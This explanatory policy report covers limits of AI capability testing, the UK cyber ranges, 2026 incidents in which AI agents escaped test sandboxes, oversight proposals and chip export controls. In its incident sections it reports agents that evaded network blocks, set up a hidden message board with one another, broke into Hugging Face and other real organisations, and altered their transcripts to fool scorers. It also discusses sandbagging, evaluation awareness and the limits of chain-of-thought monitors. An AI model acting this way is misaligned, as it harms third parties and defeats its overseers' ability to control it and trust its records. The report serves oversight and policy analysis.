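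The bound assumes that the runs are independent and have the same probability of success, like tosses of one coin. Real tests often violate this assumption. For example, a faulty tool may spoil all 300 runs, which then provide little more evidence than a single run. Applying the bound to real use also assumes that the tests resemble what customers will do. But a malicious user searches for unusual wording that gets past a safeguard, and can then reuse and share it. The safeguard's failures then come in clusters, which the average rate in testing does little to predict.

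### The British cyber ranges

UK AISI's cyber ranges provide some of the best public evidence of what frontier models can do. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to the goal.

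AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment. The institute warned against reading much into that failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

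A few weeks later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its training. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people concluded Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from the early version, whereas the organisations given access to the model received the stronger one. A pre-deployment evaluation can go out of date in the same way if the developer keeps training the model after the test.

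The Last Ones, a test network, has no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. By the summer, less prominent models could sometimes do this too. NIST reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 6 or 7.

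UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for ordinary business, management and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, helped review the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete path through the defences.

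In the Zero Energy test, a model starts on one computer with access to the network but no login details. It must obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The testers told the models only this objective. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

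UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The models had formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer can easily afford, but the 3 million runs needed to bound a rare event's probability at one in a million would cost about $500 million.

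The table gives the number of complete solutions and, for each result, a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
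| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

In the blog post quoted by The Jakarta Post, UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability inside the simulated network, since better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. But the danger to real companies could be lower than in the test, because several conditions made the simulated network easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no security team and no human or AI to respond to an alarm. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards.

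Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, also quotes the institute's explanation that a misconfiguration in the range gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The results are therefore strong evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether they can get in. In the next version, UK AISI plans to run separate tests for models starting outside the network and models starting inside it.

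Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, took a similar view of the result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he thought the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies by themselves.

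### From the test to the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the unreliable link between a system's performance in tests and its usefulness or danger in the real world. They found that tests often overstate how useful a system will be, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Barnett and Thiergart worry about the opposite error, in which a model does more in the world than it did in the test. Both errors can occur with the same model. A company may be disappointed by a model with a high score because it needs reliable results in messy conditions. A patient attacker may get more from the same model than the tests showed, because the attacker can spend more than the testers did and needs only one success.

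The gap is particularly wide in biology, because many tests consist of written questions, whereas making a pathogen takes practical skill with living material. Hong and co-authors ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. The main endpoint was completing the whole sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. This difference was well within what chance would produce.

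If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages represent only about four successes in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation puts AI's true effect on the success rate anywhere between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI had doubled the rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence that they gave no help. It did not examine what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

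The result is also weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with this year's models, and such trials take much longer than a capture-the-flag test. Negative results can go out of date quickly. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed every attempt it completed. Progress in laboratory work may be slower, since a novice still needs materials and steady hands, but the trial would have to be repeated to find out.

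Developers have had to decide on safeguards without this evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help for novices seeking biological weapons. The trial, with about nine successes in total, could not have ruled out such help either, so it doesn't show that the companies were wrong.

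### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes failures even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. When UK AISI placed an open-source agent in one of its closed-off test environments, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures.

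A model that recognises that it is being tested might behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, which would make its tendencies look safer than they are. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that does badly on a hacking test on purpose, so that its developer adopts weaker security than the model's real ability requires.

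One proposed remedy is to train the model further on examples of the task, so that it learns to perform at its best. People have to supply those examples, so this might work for known software flaws but would not work for an attack that humans haven't discovered.

Evaluation awareness mainly affects reassuring results, in which a model fails a task or resists a temptation. It does not weaken a confirmed success. The Astra models solved Zero Energy, whether or not they recognised it as a test.

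### Running out of hard tasks

Even an honest model with a generous budget can be hard to measure if it solves every task. UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The institute could calculate a time horizon for it only by keeping the cap of 2.5 million tokens, which artificially lowers scores, because the success rates without the cap were too high for the calculation to work.

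METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. In May 2026 it said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To measure longer ones, a tester has to invent tasks that would take an expert days or weeks, pay experts to attempt them, and finish before the next models arrive. METR wrote in its note on measuring models that many benchmarks based on human ability stop being useful when models become very good.

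Harder tests can restore some ability to measure progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware, graded from Easy to Elite. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the set can still measure further improvement. For the reasons already given about failures, this result is not evidence that Astra is incapable of Elite attacks.

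### Can the tests still give a warning?

Supporters of testing can accept nearly all of these limits and still defend it. Their case requires a series of tests, with similar methods and strong elicitation, to show the direction and speed of change early enough for people to prepare, rather than one test to prove a model safe.

UK AISI's cyber evaluations are useful for comparing models over time. Their low token cap makes each measured time horizon too short, but the institute applied the same cap to every model. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and removing any single model from the data left it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster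 trend.

Predicting when a model will reach a particular capability threshold has proved much harder. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used the test. Barnett and Thiergart had described this weakness in 2024. Developers hope that a less dangerous "precursor" ability will appear first and leave time to add safeguards, but the dangerous ability may follow before the next test or arrive at the same time. The success rate on Zero Energy jumped from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with the next model tested.

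However, models had gone from barely managing beginner tasks to completing The Last Ones within about two years, so anyone following those results had good reason to expect stronger attacks soon, even without knowing exactly when. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can inform policy and mark the latest point at which somebody must act, but they object to waiting for a bad result before doing anything.

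The NCSC used Zero Energy as a warning of this sort. It told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to repair flaws in exposed systems within hours, and to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. Its rough deadline was 2027, when Haigh expects abilities comparable to Astra's to reach models that anyone can download, because UK AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months.

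## What can go wrong before a model is released?

A frontier model starts acting on real computers well before its developer releases it. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, the model can run programs, install software and sometimes browse the web. Capability evaluations give it similar tools, often with its safeguards switched off. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the think tank IAPS, notes that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them.

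In 2026, AI agents in training or testing broke into the systems of a technology company, a government health agency and several other organisations. Some of the risk therefore begins before a pre-deployment evaluation, which may never happen if the developer does not plan to release the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of training runs two months earlier. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach. The agent kept trying, and eventually tried to break into an internal server that supplied approved software. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file used the same server to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the server had become a message board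 for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents were using what they had learned there to get onto the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a cyber evaluation. But the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents, which had gained administrator control of the server, overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI then took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

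The main evaluation was ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. The model most responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. On 8 July, agents running on this model found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server.

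*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

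The agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to get a passing score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but after reading a public paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check whether they had exploited the intended flaw to get it. They targeted Hugging Face because it might have records of other ExploitGym runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were running commands on the company's servers. They took control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag.

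Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke in and more than seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message giving permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

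The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts showed at least one command that differed from the one that had run. These alterations were small, and the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But human testers rely on the same transcripts to tell real success from cheating, so an altered transcript could mislead them too.

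The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine why OpenAI had missed the warnings or whether its fixes would work, so the evidence on both points comes only from OpenAI.

### Other incidents in 2026

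The other known cases have different causes. In some, an environment thought to be closed turned out to be open. In others, the testers had given the agent internet access on purpose.

| Incident | Agents' task | Internet access | Time until the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Cyber evaluation | Blocked, but agents got around the block | 8 days after the break-in |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Cyber evaluation | Open by mistake | About three months for the earliest case |
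| UK AISI, open-source project | Cyber evaluation | Open on purpose | 3 days |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | Agent was looking for information online | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Search task in training | Blocked, but an agent got around the block | 15 minutes |

Anthropic found its three cases by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that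 ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. That figure is a poor guide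 to its general behaviour because later agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules.

The Medicare case looks most like ordinary use, though it did not involve a customer using a released product. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation and the agent lacked the usual safeguards.

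OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in November, shows that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the next day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

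In the September case, an agent in training had to identify a person from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system further.

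These cases do not show how often agents misbehave. Developers found several only by searching old records, and companies that have not searched may have similar cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### Would ordinary security be enough?

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. If that is also true of the other cases, developers need better sandboxes and monitoring, and the incidents are a weak argument for new government powers.

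A good deal of evidence supports this view. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, and the company says its usual safeguards would have blocked them. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags signs of misconduct, but the company was not running it on the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

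OpenAI's estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would perform in the next incident, because the company improved the monitor using lessons from this one. Chain-of-thought monitoring also works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that it doesn't always, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out. OpenAI says it designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

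Containment has also proved difficult for a company that was trying hard. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents combined several unknown flaws. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, the agents found another within days. The September agent escaped after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. But OpenAI noticed that escape in minutes instead of days, and the agent only put questions to a chatbot. Security had improved, though it still depended on a person to stop the run.

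A better sandbox would not change what the models try to do. In all four of its runs against the real company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to its prototype, and that training had then rewarded them. The remedy is to change the training, but this may be only partly effective, because in September the reward signal already penalised what the agent did.

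The incidents also do not show that AI has escaped human control in the strong sense. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and its newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. The incidents support her first claim better than her second, since at least one smaller warning followed within weeks.

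The security argument is therefore right about many of the immediate causes, but it does not establish who should ensure that developers take the precautions. OpenAI had a monitor that might have prevented the attack but did not use it where it was needed. Neither a pre-deployment evaluation nor an export control would have required OpenAI to use the monitor there.

### AI research behind closed doors

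AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. If this speeds up research enough, dangerous abilities could appear inside a company faster than officials can learn about them or staff can develop safeguards. Even good containment would not prevent this, because it can happen while the models do exactly the work their developer gives them.

If a developer keeps a new model internal for three months while working at twice its former pace, its internal systems will end up six months of ordinary progress ahead of anything outside testers have seen. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this problem adaptation lag. They also worry that people would understand less of the research as AI took over more of it. An agent with its own goals could then falsify a safety experiment or use the company's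 compute for unapproved work.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its output. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 1.9, just short of a doubling, but its upper figure is 3.

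### Proposals for earlier oversight

Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds and the precautions a developer should have in place before reaching each one. They drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and government.

A developer reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would cost it more productivity than losing half of its engineers and researchers. By then, they recommend, it should:

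1. make sure that its staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and what makes them safe, even where AI does the work;
2. have reliable tools to detect AI agents that misuse the company's compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with the help of no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before that point, a developer should:

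3. promptly tell its home government about any catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally;
4. have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software, including model weights.

Clymer and colleagues concede that the second threshold may never be crossed, since nobody knows whether AI research can accelerate that much. The first may already be close. If AI makes Anthropic's research 1.9 times as fast, then giving up AI would slow that research by about 47%. Losing half the staff might slow it no more than that, because the remaining staff would still have all the compute. This is a rough comparison based on one outside estimate, but it suggests that the first two recommendations are already due at the leading companies. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take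 more than two years to prepare.

The second recommendation also includes an incident response plan, under which a developer restricts agents that act suspiciously and, if necessary, shuts them down. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's tools detected the agents in June, but the staff on call let the run continue. Detection is useful only if somebody has the authority to stop a run and clear instructions about when to do it. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

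Rosen and Covino want the government to examine the models that AI companies use internally. They argue that existing testing agreements appear to cover only models a company intends to release, so CAISI should negotiate new ones for models in internal use. They also want CAISI to test for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research, on a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is five to nine times its current budget.

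Their plan relies on voluntary agreements, which a developer might refuse because its internal models may reveal trade secrets or because a worrying result could prompt the government to intervene. Testing by outsiders also creates risks, as UK AISI discovered when its agents targeted real people. A single evaluation of each finished internal model would not always come early enough, since OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training.

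Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating internal models continuously, which would better address the timing problem. Embedded evaluators could do some of this during training. They might have noticed the messages in May, but OpenAI's own staff did notice them, and the agents still had internet access in July.

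## How do chip export controls work, and how much do they slow a rival?

Chip export controls take effect before there is a model to test. A rival that can't get enough chips can't train a frontier system, whether it plans to sell the system, keep it inside the company or give it to an army. The controls have made compute much scarcer in China, but they haven't stopped Chinese developers. The best Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year.

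### Why the controls target chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips for training frontier models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chips are easier to control than ideas because officials can count them, trace them to a handful of suppliers and inspect them in a warehouse. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises export controls but agrees that this practicality explains much of their appeal. The paper traces the policy partly to Ben Buchanan, who argued that chips gave the United States a more durable advantage than data or algorithms because so few places produce them.

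China has trouble making substitutes. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that American and allied equipment controls have held SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, at an older generation of production technology.

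BIS decides which chips need a licence largely by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit of compute, scores about 15,800. An exporter who wants to send a chip above the licensing threshold to a restricted country or company must apply to BIS, which can refuse, approve or attach conditions. Under the foreign direct product rule, the licence requirement also covers chips made outside the United States if they depend on American technology. The controls also take into account who owns the buyer, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

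Enforcement depends heavily on sellers checking their customers. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and violators risk fines and criminal charges. But few officials look for missing chips in person. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says only eight export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, including one for all of Southeast Asia. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress pays for the extra positions.

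### The rules from 2022 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security says its controls are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China chips with high processing performance if their interconnect bandwidth was below the threshold.

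In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS added a threshold for performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size, so that buyers couldn't simply combine many smaller chips. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries. It reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

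The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring licences for most of the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import unlimited chips. China and the other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get more by making security commitments to the United States. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

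Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The formal rescission took another 18 months. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS left the older controls on China in place and warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military use. A red flag obliges the seller to look more closely at a sale but does not ban it.

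The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more recent chip than the H100 from the same Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers. On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
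- Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must verify each product's performance and security.
- Eligible H200s that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% tariff.

The volume cap limits China's share of chips rather than the total it can buy, so the cap rises whenever American purchases do. Examining the chip in a laboratory doesn't reveal what the buyer will train on it.

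So far Beijing has restricted sales of H200 chips to China at least as much as Washington has. The United States approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But The Indian Express reported in November that Chinese regulators were withholding approval for large-scale imports, and that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese officials told AI companies to run their finished models on domestic chips, and considered allowing H200s only for advanced research and development.

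Nvidia then stopped shipping as well. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it no longer shipped them and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought compute equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China. It is also close to the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which calculate about as fast as H100s.

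Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave 700,000. The results are reassuringly close, but both methods depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the diversion, and treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible.

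Two cases account for about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. Mint describes an indictment with the same figure in which an American officer visited a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 to check a company's servers. The company allegedly showed the officer dummy servers carrying stickers peeled from the real ones.

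The other large case is the suspected but unproven diversion of chips by Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the 50,000 unexplained chips may have gone to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), but by mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department had not blacklisted the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). He returned 11 days later.

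Other evidence, independent of both cases, supports the general picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, through obscure suppliers. Those purchases are tiny, but most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defence industry.

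### Rented chips and the November rule

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't explicitly say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. It had earlier advised that the controls didn't cover cloud computing as such, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand.

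The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets 24% of its AI compute in 2026 by renting chips remotely and 22% from smuggled chips, with the rest coming from Chinese chips and legal imports. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that the institute expected the rented share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth in November, but estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are much larger than clusters of Chinese chips. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of all China's compute, so these shares are uncertain.

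The US government could have acted earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the inaction might be deliberate, since letting Chinese companies rent chips allows the government to observe what they do, preserves sales for American firms and leaves it something to restrict later. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the government neither enforced nor replaced the diffusion rule.

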